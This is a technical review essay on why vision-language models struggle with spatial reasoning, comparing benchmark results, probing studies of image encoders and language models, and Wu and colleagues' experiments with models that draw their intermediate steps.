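The evidence supports the modest premise in Wu and colleagues' argument, that imagery is useful. People with typical imagery find hidden objects a little faster and may remember more of what a scene contained. But the evidence contradicts the premise that people need visual images to reason about space, at least for the rotation, layout and planning tasks that researchers have tried. The main disadvantage of aphantasia in these tasks is slowness, which appears in only some of them.

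The evidence better supports a narrower premise, that people usually reason about space with representations of position, shape and movement that can exist without colour, texture or any visual experience. These representations need not be verbal. M.X.'s comparison of angles and the analytic strategies in Kay and colleagues' study suggest that people can sometimes reason about space without imagining movement, although in both cases they were looking at the shapes at the time.

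## Where current models fail on spatial tasks, and where the information is lost

People can reason about space without visual images, but a model might still lack a representation that it needs. Benchmarks from late 2026 show which spatial tasks are hard for models. Experiments on the inner workings of VLMs test whether spatial detail is lost or goes unused between the image encoder and the language model (the transfer reading).

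### An uneven record

*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 questions about what an image or short video implies but doesn't directly show. The AI company Elorian built it with Scale AI. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every point on a human-written rubric. In one question, models have to tell which way the wind is blowing from a striped flag. The correct answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models answered "right to left" on all three attempts.

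The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% overall, compared with 93.1% for people. It trailed people by about as much on other kinds of questions as on spatial ones: 41 points on physical and spatial questions, 39 on questions about what happened earlier or will happen next, and 43 on social questions, such as whether the people around an aircraft are visitors or crew.

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of a room across viewpoints. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views of a computer-generated room. Three show the same room from different positions, and the fourth shows it after a single change. The model has to find the view that contradicts the others. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, got 39.7% right, and ten people together got 83.3%. Guessing would give 25%.

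| Change to the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two objects | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Replacing or recolouring an object | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Mirroring the whole room | 64.4% | 95.0% |
| Removing an object | 61.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving an object | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| Turning an object | 7.2% | 76.0% |

The overall scores depend on the mix of questions, since almost 60% of them involve moving or turning an object. If all six kinds of change counted equally, Astra Pro would average about 56% and people 89%.

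The other five models scored below 25%, and so did Astra Pro when an object had turned. Random guessing would have scored higher. The models evidently respond to the pictures, but they often choose an unchanged view that only looks different, for example because a basketball is out of the frame. In 100 trial questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one for four of the six kinds of change. Astra Pro then found every swap and removal, and its score for moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. It can notice such changes when the views are easy to compare, and its main difficulty is telling a change in the room from a change in viewpoint.

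In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent produces floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, each from about 20 photographs. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 0.586, the same as people, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The comparison is rough, because people tried only 12 of the apartments. The score also depends mostly on which rooms connect to which and doesn't distinguish a plan from its mirror image, so a model can do well without getting left and right correct.

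Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, where they have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted setup raised the score without changing the model's visual pathway.

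A single missing component seems unlikely to explain all of the failures. One model nearly matches people at spotting swapped objects but is wrong about turned objects 93% of the time. A missing component needed only for tracking movement and rotation could explain that gap, since moved and turned objects produce the lowest scores, but it would not explain why GPT-6 Astra does as badly on social questions as on spatial ones. The best score on Blueprint-Bench 2 has also risen steadily, by about 0.04 a month, which looks more like gradual improvement in several abilities than the sudden arrival of one missing component.

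### What the image encoder retains

To find out what information a model has at a given stage, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact, such as the position of a dot, from the larger model's vectors at that stage. If the probe succeeds with new pictures, those vectors must contain the fact in some form.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that leading VLMs struggled with simple tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap. Probes of the encoders in two small VLMs reached at least 99.47% accuracy on the circle task and on a task that involved counting line crossings, so the encoders had retained the information the models needed to answer.

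Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found the same with scatter plots. Each plot had up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. The three VLMs they tested correctly answered between 55% and 69.3% of questions about such things as the position of the red square or the distance between two points. All three could count a single point, but none could count 16. Yet linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, recovered positions from all three encoders with 100% accuracy. The test plots used combinations of coordinates that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not simply have memorised the answers.

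Positions on a flat plot are fairly easy to encode. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examined whether models encode how far a textured surface slants away from the viewer, which is closer to three-dimensional vision. The vectors for the raw patches contained almost no information about slant, but the encoder's later layers did contain this information. An encoder therefore computes some geometry that is not explicit in the pixels. Probes of four VLMs with different encoders located the main problem where the language model reads the visual features.

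*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) used pairs of pictures, each pair showing a solid object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. One task was to count the blocks of each colour, and an answer was correct only if every count was right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. However, the best models did better than people at judging whether an object would fit inside a container.

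One of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, counted all the colours correctly for only 3.0% of objects. A probe of its encoder, trained on 800 other objects, did so for 61.7%. Simpler probes, which averaged the vectors of all the patches and learned from only 100 objects, never exceeded 3.5%, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. Even the better probe fell well short of people, but its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training examples, so 61.7% may understate what the encoder retained.

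Studies disagree about whether the encoder is at fault. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that encoders captured the arrangement of objects poorly, which limited the models' spatial understanding, but it attributes counting errors to the language model. Some of the models in that study, such as BLIP-2, are several years old. For newer models, the evidence on balance suggests that encoders retain much more spatial information than the models' answers show.

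### What projection passes on

Projection does not seem to destroy spatial detail by, for example, compressing the encoder's output. If it did, a probe should do worse after projection than before. In the block experiment, a probe recovered all the colour counts for 61.7% of objects from the encoder's output and 65.0% from the visual tokens that Qwen3.5-27B's language model receives after projection. The probes in *Vision language models are blind* also solved their tasks both before and after projection.

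Older models show a similar pattern even when they only have to recognise objects in photographs. According to *Response Wide Shut?*, probes of BLIP-2 reached 98.0% accuracy at the encoder and 99.0% after projection. A probe of the states from which the model produced its response reached 57.6%, and the model's written answers were only 38.0% accurate.

Given these results, compression is unlikely to cause most failures, although it could still matter for very small details or for models with few visual tokens. The remaining version of the transfer explanation is that the language model receives the information but does not use it.

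### What the language model uses

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between encoders and whole models. It tests four image encoders, each alone and as part of a VLM. In one task, a reference picture has one dot on it, a second picture has four dots labelled A to D, and the goal is to find which of the four marks the same point as the reference dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the patch under the reference dot with its vectors for the patches under the other four, and chose the most similar. To test the VLM, they showed it both pictures and asked for a letter.

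The results below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. The last column shows the VLM's accuracy when given a blank picture.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole VLM | VLM with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer to the camera | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching a point across two pictures of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
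| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Finding the picture of a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Matching artistic styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On several tasks, the VLM did no better with the pictures than without them. Its bias toward particular letters was also similar in both conditions, possibly because the language model was relying on patterns learned from text. The other three encoders gave similar results. Fu and colleagues then repeated the encoder's test on the visual tokens at each later stage and found that projection and most of the language model's layers preserved the information.

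The comparison favours the encoder in two ways. The researchers specified which patches to compare, whereas the VLM had to find the labelled dots and interpret the question. The developers of these VLMs had also trained only the projection layer, so the language model had not been trained to use images. Fu and colleagues partly answer both objections. They tuned extra input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, which should have helped the model interpret the task, but performance improved only slightly. They also found large drops in performance in three widely used VLMs whose developers had trained the whole system.

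*DepthLM*, a 2026 study of how well VLMs estimate distances, suggests that part of the problem is finding the right place in the picture. It identifies the bottlenecks as "pixel reference", which means linking a question to a particular point in the picture, and uncertainty about the camera. After the researchers marked the points visually and adjusted for the camera, training on text answers made small VLMs more than twice as accurate as leading ones, without changing the architecture or adding a component that outputs a map of distances.

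Studies disagree about what happens to spatial information inside the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues found that positions became harder to decode with a linear probe once they reached the language model. Probe accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover, but it stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best of the three models at listing the coordinates of points. A linear probe can only find information in a simple form, so a drop may mean that the language model has rearranged the information rather than lost it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model refined some of the visual information it received, but that other visual information inside it made perception worse.

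A language model can do some of the encoder's work. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled parts of the self-attention in three VLMs, so that the vector for each patch contained less information about the rest of the picture. The language model largely made up for this. It is therefore not a purely verbal system that needs a finished description from the encoder.

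However, the language model seems to rely heavily on names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) asked models to match things with and without familiar names across pictures. The models did much better on things with familiar names, although probes showed that the models' internal vectors contained enough information to match both kinds. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed most of the gap.

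This is the most direct support for Wu and colleagues' description of VLMs as reasoning mainly in words. But the same study trained other models on the matching task itself, without teaching them names. These did better than the models taught names and seemed to depend less on verbal categories. A VLM can evidently learn to compare shapes by their appearance, so its preference for names comes at least partly from its training and not from the lack of a visual pathway.

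Highlighting the relevant part of a picture also helps. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the language model's own deeper layers to identify the regions containing relevant evidence, then masked the picture to highlight them. This improved accuracy in four families of models without further training. The models had already located the evidence before the masking, but had given it too little weight in their answers.

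### What further training changes

If the language model fails to use information it already receives, training it alone should help. Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the projection layer and the language model separately, and on most tasks training the language model gave the largest improvement. In the block experiment, training only Qwen3.5-27B's language model on 800 examples raised its accuracy at counting every colour from 3.0% to 68.6%.

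The probe had learned from the same 800 objects, and it recovered the counts for 65.0% of new ones. The fair comparison is therefore with the trained model, which did about as well, rather than with the untrained model. The untrained model had not learned to extract the counts from its visual tokens, but its architecture did not prevent it from learning to do so.

Cao and colleagues had similar but less complete success with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained its language model on 700 questions, leaving the encoder and projection layer unchanged, then tested it on 201 questions about different rooms. It scored 21.9% before training, slightly below chance, and 33.3% after training on only the correct answer letters. When the training also included written explanations of what had changed and which views showed it, the score rose to 41.8%.

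The written explanations helped the model only with turned objects. It found 23.9% of them before training, 32.8% after learning from answers alone and 58.2% after learning from explanations as well. Its score for moved objects was the same with or without the explanations, and it got no better at noticing replaced or recoloured objects. Text alone can evidently teach a VLM something about orientation. This counts against a strong version of the knowledge reading, in which models can learn such things only by predicting visual data.

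The gains are fragile, though. When Cao and colleagues showed the same four views in different orders, the model that had learned from explanations averaged 38.9%, but it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders. Four independent guesses, each with a 38.9% chance of being right, would all be right about 2% of the time, so the model had learned something, but its answers to most questions still depended on which view came first. The further gain from explanations could also be due to chance ($p = 0.064$), since the researchers trained each version only once.

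More training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their three VLMs on 100,000 scatter-plot questions. The best improved from 67.1% to 85.9%, and the other two reached about 78%. They conclude that the architecture imposes limits. Alternatively, these fairly small models may have needed a different kind of training, as the success of explanations in *Same Space or Not* suggests. In either case, a model can still answer incorrectly after extensive training, even when probes of its encoder score 100%.

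The model that had learned to count blocks also failed to combine counting with comparing when it answered directly from pictures, although it could do each step separately. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* asked it which colours were most common, which can be worked out from a correct set of counts. It was right 35.0% of the time when it answered from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when it was given its own counts as text, rising to 99.4% in cases where those counts were correct.

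### Comparing models with people

Three studies from 2025 compare models with people on tasks from psychology. The models are now old, but the studies help separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning.

In *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning*, Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2025) tested GPT-4o on pictures of a figure with a cube nearby. The easier task, Level 1 perspective-taking, was to say whether the cube was in front of the figure or behind it. Children can do comparable tasks by age two. The harder Level 2 task was to say whether the cube was on the figure's left or right. People take longer to answer this the further they have to imagine turning, up to 180 degrees.

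GPT-4o was perfect at Level 1, so it could tell which way the figure was facing and where the cube was. At Level 2 it began to fail when the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees, because it tended to answer from the camera's point of view. Giving it written steps, including a rule to reverse left and right if the figure faced the camera, greatly improved its answers at 180 degrees but not at angles between 90 and 180.

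Leonard and colleagues take this as a sign that language is not precise enough for spatial reasoning. But their rule did not cover a figure who is facing sideways. A more complete one is easy to state. Let $x$ measure distance to the camera's right and $y$ distance away from the camera. If the figure faces in the direction $(f_x, f_y)$ and the cube is at $(d_x, d_y)$ from the figure, then the cube is on the figure's left when

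$$f_x d_y - f_y d_x > 0.$$

For example, if the figure faces the camera's right, its direction is $(1, 0)$. A cube directly beyond it, at $(0, 1)$, gives $1 \times 1 - 0 \times 0 = 1$, so the cube is on its left. The experiment shows that GPT-4o did not work this out for itself, but it does not show that words and numbers are too imprecise for the task.

Leonard and colleagues also compared a smaller VLM, LLaVA 1.5, with the brain activity of one person watching videos of human actions. The model's internal vectors resembled activity in the ventral stream, which helps people recognise things, slightly more than in the dorsal stream, which handles space and movement. But when the researchers trained a separate model to predict the brain activity from LLaVA's vectors, it predicted both streams about equally well. They had not expected this result, and suggest that spatial information is present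 in LLaVA but not prominent, which agrees with the probing studies.

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, propose that VLMs cannot examine a picture one step at a time, as people do when they move their attention from one part to another. VLMs can reason in steps, but only in words. If so, models should do worst on the problems that take people longest. The researchers tested this with geometric patterns, overlapping shapes to count, and letters to rotate mentally. People's response times and the models' accuracy correlated at −0.73 across 37 geometric concepts and −0.88 across angles of rotation up to 90 degrees.

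These correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because a problem can be slow for people and hard for a model for unrelated reasons. Budny and colleagues' experiments that gave models extra help are more informative. A model trained in written reasoning counted separate shapes of different colours with 99.7% accuracy, apparently because it could name them one by one. The same training did not significantly improve its counting of overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3 became almost perfect at the rotation task when it could use software to crop and turn the picture, but the software did not help with overlapping shapes.

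The two failures seem to have different causes. The model could compare the two letters once software had rotated one of them, so it had been unable to do the rotation itself. This supports the workspace reading, according to which models reason badly because they cannot make and change images. With overlapping shapes, the model apparently could not tell where one shape ended and the next began, and neither more reasoning nor a closer view solved this. This second failure is one of perception, although the experiment cannot show whether the encoder failed to separate the shapes or the language model failed to use the separation.

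*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) covers intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. Budny and colleagues cite it as evidence that a significant gap between models and people remained, but note that it shows when models fail rather than why. Results on some of Elorian's questions suggest that newer models still make mistakes about simple mechanics. When shown an aircraft engine, GPT-6 Astra and two other models repeatedly answered that the cage around the shaft would spin with it, although bolts hold the cage to the engine casing. The models may have failed to notice the bolts or to understand what they do, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which.

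### When the experimenters supply the missing information

A better way to tell lost input from missing reasoning is to give the model the information it may have failed to extract. If its answers improve, it could already reason well enough. Cao and colleagues tried this with 100 questions from *Same Space or Not*. They chose the questions partly by how Astra Pro had answered them before, so its original score of 24% is not a fair baseline. Astra Pro scored 40% when advised to compare landmarks across the views, and 61% when also given each camera's exact position, direction and lens details.

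Almost half of that improvement came from moved objects, where correct answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 20, all 14 with a valid explanation. This suggests that Astra Pro had mainly lacked accurate camera positions on these questions. The camera details helped less with turned objects, where correct answers rose from 3 to 7 out of 18, and made no difference to mirrored rooms, which stayed at 6 out of 15. The errors on turned objects therefore look more like failures of reasoning, unless the model also misjudges which way an object is facing in each view. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra built a rough three-dimensional reconstruction of each room and inspected it from the cameras' positions, but still found only 3 of the 18 turned objects.

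Researchers at Zhejiang University report a larger effect from supplying spatial information. *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes their benchmark, SpaceCast-Bench, which has 3,862 questions about spatial relations in real rooms. Many require the model to imagine a change first, such as moving a bed 1.5 metres north. The best of 21 models scored 58.0%, and people scored 87.2%. When the researchers added a text description of every object's position, size and orientation, the closed commercial models improved by an average of 30.7 points and general models with downloadable weights by 10.9.

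These models could therefore predict the result of a change much better when they did not have to work out the original layout from photographs. For many of the questions, this favours the transfer reading over the workspace reading, since the text gave the models no new ability to draw. But the improvement does not mean that the encoder had lost the layout, because no single photograph gives the distance between two objects or the position of the camera. A model has to infer these by combining several views, which is already a kind of spatial reasoning.

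Giving a model exact coordinates does not always help. Tartaglini and colleagues gave their models the correct coordinates of every point in a scatter plot. This made LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision much better at questions about individual points, so they had been worse at reading the plot than at reasoning about it. But the coordinates consistently made the models worse at questions about overall patterns, such as how strongly two quantities correlate or which cluster a point belongs to. As Larkin and Simon found with diagrams, a list can contain all the necessary information and still make a pattern hard to find. This is some evidence that pictures help VLMs in a way that equivalent lists do not, although the lists for these questions had 16 to 128 points, and their length may have distracted the models.

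## The test of models trained to draw their intermediate steps

Wu and colleagues tested the visual superiority hypothesis by training the same model to solve spatial problems in up to three ways. One version drew the situation at each step, another described it in words or symbols, and a third did neither. If models reason badly because they have no visual workspace, the version that draws should do best. The experiment is based on a theory meant to specify on which tasks this should happen.

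### One state and many observations

In the theory, each observation $o$ is a function of the problem's hidden true state $s$:

$$o = e_\phi(s).$$

Here $\phi$ specifies the kind of observation, such as a photograph from a certain camera position or a description with a certain emphasis. Wu and colleagues call this a multi-observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "multi-observable" means each state can be observed in many ways.

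Their proofs split each observation into two operations, $o = g(f(s))$. $f$ selects part of the state, for example the positions of the cup and the plate but not their colours, and $g$ turns this selection into words or a picture. They also assume that an ideal solver would reason the same way with either form. On these assumptions, a picture has no advantage in which parts of the state it can select. It can be better only if words lose part of the selection, or if pictures are easier for the model to produce correctly or to use.

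### Two sources of error

Theorem 1 concerns the price of writing or drawing an observation at every step. Let $Q$ be the question, $I$ the input images and $A$ the answer. An ideal solver produces its steps and answer with probabilities $p$, and the trained model with probabilities $p_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal ones, and is zero if they match exactly. For a solution with $H$ steps,

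$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid Q,I)\,\|\,p_\theta(A \mid Q,I)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(r_i \mid R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(r_i \mid R_i))\big] + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(o_i \mid \tilde R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(o_i \mid \tilde R_i))\big].$$

$R_i$ is everything before step $i$, and $\tilde R_i$ also includes the reasoning $r_i$ in that step. The first sum adds up the errors in reasoning and counts the final answer as one more step. The second adds up the errors in the observations. The bound holds because the error in the answer alone cannot exceed the error in the whole solution, which is the sum of the errors at each stage.

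Suppose a model has to unfold a sheet of paper in four steps. With made-up errors of 0.05 for each of five pieces of reasoning and 0.1 for each of four drawings, the limit is $5 \times 0.05 + 4 \times 0.1 = 0.65$. If the model doesn't draw, the drawing errors disappear, but each piece of reasoning becomes harder because the model has to keep track of the sheet internally. Drawing looks better if the error for each piece of reasoning then rises to 0.2, which makes the limit 1.0, but worse if it rises only to 0.1, which makes the limit 0.5.

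The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a lower total doesn't guarantee more correct answers. The limit can also be very loose for pictures, because a drawing in a slightly wrong shade of grey adds to the second sum even if the shade is irrelevant to the answer.

*How and What to Imagine?* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. BAGEL, the model from Wu and colleagues' experiment, drew pictures to connect two views of a scene, and a separate VLM received these drawings as an extra image. Panoramas helped the VLM count objects and judge distances and directions. Top-down plans helped with two kinds of spatial question but lowered overall accuracy, because BAGEL got the layout only partly right.

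### How much an observation can add

Theorem 2 concerns the benefit. The entropy $\mathbb{H}$ measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information $\mathbb{I}$ is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $O$ be the observations that the model has produced so far, and $T$ the question together with the earlier reasoning. The model also has the original picture, $o_0$. The observations then reduce uncertainty about the next piece of reasoning, $r_i$, by

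$$\mathbb{H}(r_i \mid o_0, T) - \mathbb{H}(r_i \mid o_0, T, O) = \mathbb{I}(O; r_i \mid o_0, T).$$

This quantity is never negative. If $s_0$ is the state in the original picture and $S$ stands for the later states that $O$ shows, it has two upper limits:

$$\mathbb{I}(O; r_i \mid o_0, T) \le \min\big(\mathbb{I}(O; S),\ \mathbb{I}(r_i; s_0, S, T)\big).$$

The first limit is how much the observations reveal about the states. The second is how much the next piece of reasoning needs from those states and the earlier reasoning. Detail beyond what that reasoning needs doesn't help, and by Theorem 1 it gives the model more to get wrong.

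A maze shows how small these quantities can be. In a 5 by 5 maze there are 25 possible positions. If all are equally likely, learning the current one provides

$$\log_2 25 \approx 4.64 \text{ bits}.$$

The words "row 2, column 4" give the solver's position in the maze. The next move is a choice among at most four directions, so it takes at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to specify. A drawing of the maze with the position marked has thousands of pixels but contains no more information about where the solver is than those words do.

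A half-unfolded sheet of paper is harder to describe. In the hardest problems that Wu and colleagues set, the sheet is an 8 by 8 grid with four folds and holes of several shapes. Their written version uses two tables of 64 entries, one showing which squares the paper covers and the other showing the holes. A model that records the folded sheet and then each of the four unfoldings writes $5 \times 128 = 640$ entries. Even these may not capture the outline, because a diagonal fold, as in one of the solutions they print, can cut a square in half, and a table with one entry per square can't show that.

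But the theory does not explain the advantage of drawing as well as this contrast suggests. A corollary in the appendix covers cases where observations reveal the state completely and every action has a definite result. The original picture then determines everything that follows, so intermediate observations do not reduce uncertainty at all. Wu and colleagues apply this to mazes. Yet drawing helped on two other tasks where the same conditions seem to hold. In one, the model has to follow a bouncing ball, and the picture shows the ball, its direction and every wall. In the other, it has to unfold a sheet after seeing all the folds.

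The explanation probably lies in the corollary's assumption of enough training data and a large enough model. A small model may fail to work out the answer even when the original picture determines it. Larkin and Simon drew the same distinction for diagrams, between the information a diagram contains and the work needed to use it.

The theorem also assumes correct observations. If a glass might fall to either side, seeing it land removes the uncertainty, but a model that draws it landing has only drawn its own guess. The drawing can help the model use information it already has, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the input and the model's training.

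### Knowledge from earlier training

Wu and colleagues therefore give a second reason for drawing: a model may have learned more about some changes from pictures than from words. For example, the internet has many videos of people folding paper but few detailed descriptions of how the sheet changes.

They support this with a general result about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Let $P$ be the distribution of the original training data and $Q$ now stand for the distribution of the new task. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Under certain assumptions, the fine-tuned model's excess error, compared with the best possible model of that kind, is with high probability at most

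$$2\varepsilon_{\text{gen}} + L\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{\mu}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)} - r\right)_+.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ comes from having limited examples and shrinks as their number grows. The second term is a penalty for starting too far from the new task. Here $r$ is how far fine-tuning can move the model's weights, and $\mu$ and $L$ describe how quickly errors change as the weights move. The plus sign means negative values count as zero. With made-up values $\mu = 4$, $L = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, a distance of 0.04 gives no penalty because $\sqrt{0.04} - 0.3$ is negative, while a distance of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.2.

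If pictures of folding are closer to the original training data than tables of symbols are, the penalty should be smaller for drawing. But pictures are also more complex, which can increase the first term. Wu and colleagues do not measure the distance for either format, so the formula gives the conditions under which drawing would help but does not predict how much.

### Seven tasks and three kinds of worked solution

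The VisWorld-Eval benchmark has seven tasks. The first five in the table require a model to simulate changes, and the last two require it to reconstruct a scene from partial views.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | The holes in a folded and punched sheet after unfolding | 2,357 | 480 |
| Multi-hop manipulation | The layout of coloured objects after a series of written changes | 2,000 | 480 |
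| Ball tracking | Which numbered hole a bouncing ball enters first | 2,254 | 1,024 |
| Maze | A path through a 5 by 5 maze | 8,448 | 480 |
| Sokoban | How to push a box onto a target without pulling it | 7,715 | 480 |
| Cube projection | How many cubes of one colour could be visible from an unseen side | 2,500 | 480 |
| Real-world spatial reasoning | Directions between cameras, objects and regions in photographs | 10,661 | 522 |

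Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BAGEL on worked solutions for each task. Programs generated many of these solutions from templates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them in more natural language. For ball tracking and Sokoban, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 wrote explanations of what changed from one picture to the next.

In the visual version of paper folding, a picture of the partly unfolded sheet follows each step. The verbal version has the two tables instead, and the implicit version leaves out both. For cube projection, the verbal version writes the unseen side as a grid of characters. For mazes, the verbal version gives coordinates, which the implicit version replaces with a placeholder. The implicit version still contains some description, such as "go down until the wall". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the verbal and implicit versions is hard to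 draw.

The visual version also learns from a different training signal. For text, BAGEL learns to make each correct word more probable. For pictures, it receives a mixture of the correct picture $o_i$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and learns to predict the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(r_{i,j}) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(o_i^t) - (\epsilon - o_i)\big\|^2.$$

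Here $r_{i,j}$ is word $j$ of reasoning step $i$, $o_i^t$ is the noisy picture, and $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The equation leaves out the context that both predictions depend on. In training, the picture term had ten times the weight of the text term.

### Where drawing helped

Wu and colleagues found that drawing significantly improved accuracy on paper folding, multi-hop manipulation, ball tracking and cube projection, and on some of the real-world questions. It gave no notable advantage on mazes or Sokoban. Their project page gives the scores of the versions that draw. The last column below shows the best result among five commercial models they tested in January 2026 without extra training.

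| Task | BAGEL before training | BAGEL trained to draw | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | 11.2% | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| Multi-hop manipulation | 31.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% |
| Ball tracking | 19.4% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Maze | 0.0% | 70.6% | 83.9% |
| Sokoban | 0.2% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| Cube projection | 26.8% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| Real-world spatial reasoning | 27.2% | 38.4% | 49.6% |

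The first two columns show the combined effect of training and drawing. The maze score, for example, rose from 0 to 70.6%, although drawing gave no advantage on that task. Isolating the effect of drawing requires comparing trained versions. According to the website AI Paper Delta's summary of Wu and colleagues' paper, the other versions scored 27.4% (verbal) and 21.1% (implicit) on paper folding, 60.2% (verbal) on cube projection and 40.0% (implicit) on manipulation. By those figures, drawing raised scores by about 12 points over written tables on paper folding and about 17 points over character grids on cube projection.

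A 12-point difference on 480 questions is about four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. All the paper-folding questions were at the highest difficulty, while the training examples ranged from one fold to four.

Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training for these tasks, did better on manipulation than the version of BAGEL that drew, and almost as well on ball tracking. A system can evidently reach scores like these without BAGEL's training in drawing. This doesn't show that drawing is useless, because Gemini 3 Flash is surely a much stronger model in other respects.

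The real-world results are less consistent. They come from six kinds of question about photographs of rooms, taken from a benchmark called MMSI-Bench:

| Question about the position of | Implicit | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| A camera and an object | 46.5% | 60.9% |
| A camera and a region | 37.3% | 54.4% |
| Two cameras | 33.1% | 29.6% |
| Two objects | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| Two regions | 31.8% | 31.6% |
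| An object and a region | 29.1% | 25.8% |
| All questions | 34.8% | 38.4% |

Drawing raised accuracy by 14 and 17 points on the first two kinds and slightly lowered it on the other four. The overall gain of 3.6 points is only a little more than one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent, so it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues focus on the two kinds that improved and attribute the other results to BAGEL's poor handling of directions and the quality of its drawings, which are sometimes blurred.

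One of their examples suggests why drawing might help most with questions about a camera. The model has to say where a potted plant is relative to the camera. It draws the view 45 degrees to the left and finds no plant. It then draws the view to the right, sees furniture that stood near the plant in the other photograph, and answers "front right". Each drawing directly tests a possible answer. To say where one object is relative to another, the model would still have to convert the camera's view into another frame of reference.

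### Fewer examples and more accurate views

For the paper-folding task, Wu and colleagues also trained versions on random subsets of 500 and 1,000 examples. The visual version needed less than a quarter as many examples to perform about as well as the verbal one. They take this as evidence that BAGEL already contained more knowledge about folding in visual form than in verbal form.

The visual version did need fewer worked solutions. But a visual solution to a problem with four folds contains several full pictures, and training on each one corrects the model across the whole sheet, so the two versions do not learn the same amount from one example. BAGEL had also seen a vast number of pictures before, and probably few tables in this notation. The fourfold difference could therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar notation.

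The comparison on cube projection looks even more one-sided. Wu and colleagues checked whether each intermediate view had the correct shape, ignoring colour. The drawn views were right more than half the time at every stack size, while the written ones were almost never right. About half the questions asked for the side opposite one shown to the model, which only requires mirroring the view shown. The version that drew was also still about 10 points more accurate in its answers on stacks of size six, which were larger than any in its training data.

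However, a program graded the written grids by matching their text against the correct grids, while Gemini 3 Pro judged the pictures. If a 5 by 5 grid has to match exactly, a model that gets each entry right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole grid right only $0.9^{25} \approx 7\%$ of the time. Gemini may have overlooked similarly small errors in the pictures, since VLMs often miss small differences between images. A fairer test would convert the written grids and the pictures into the same grid format and count the correct squares.

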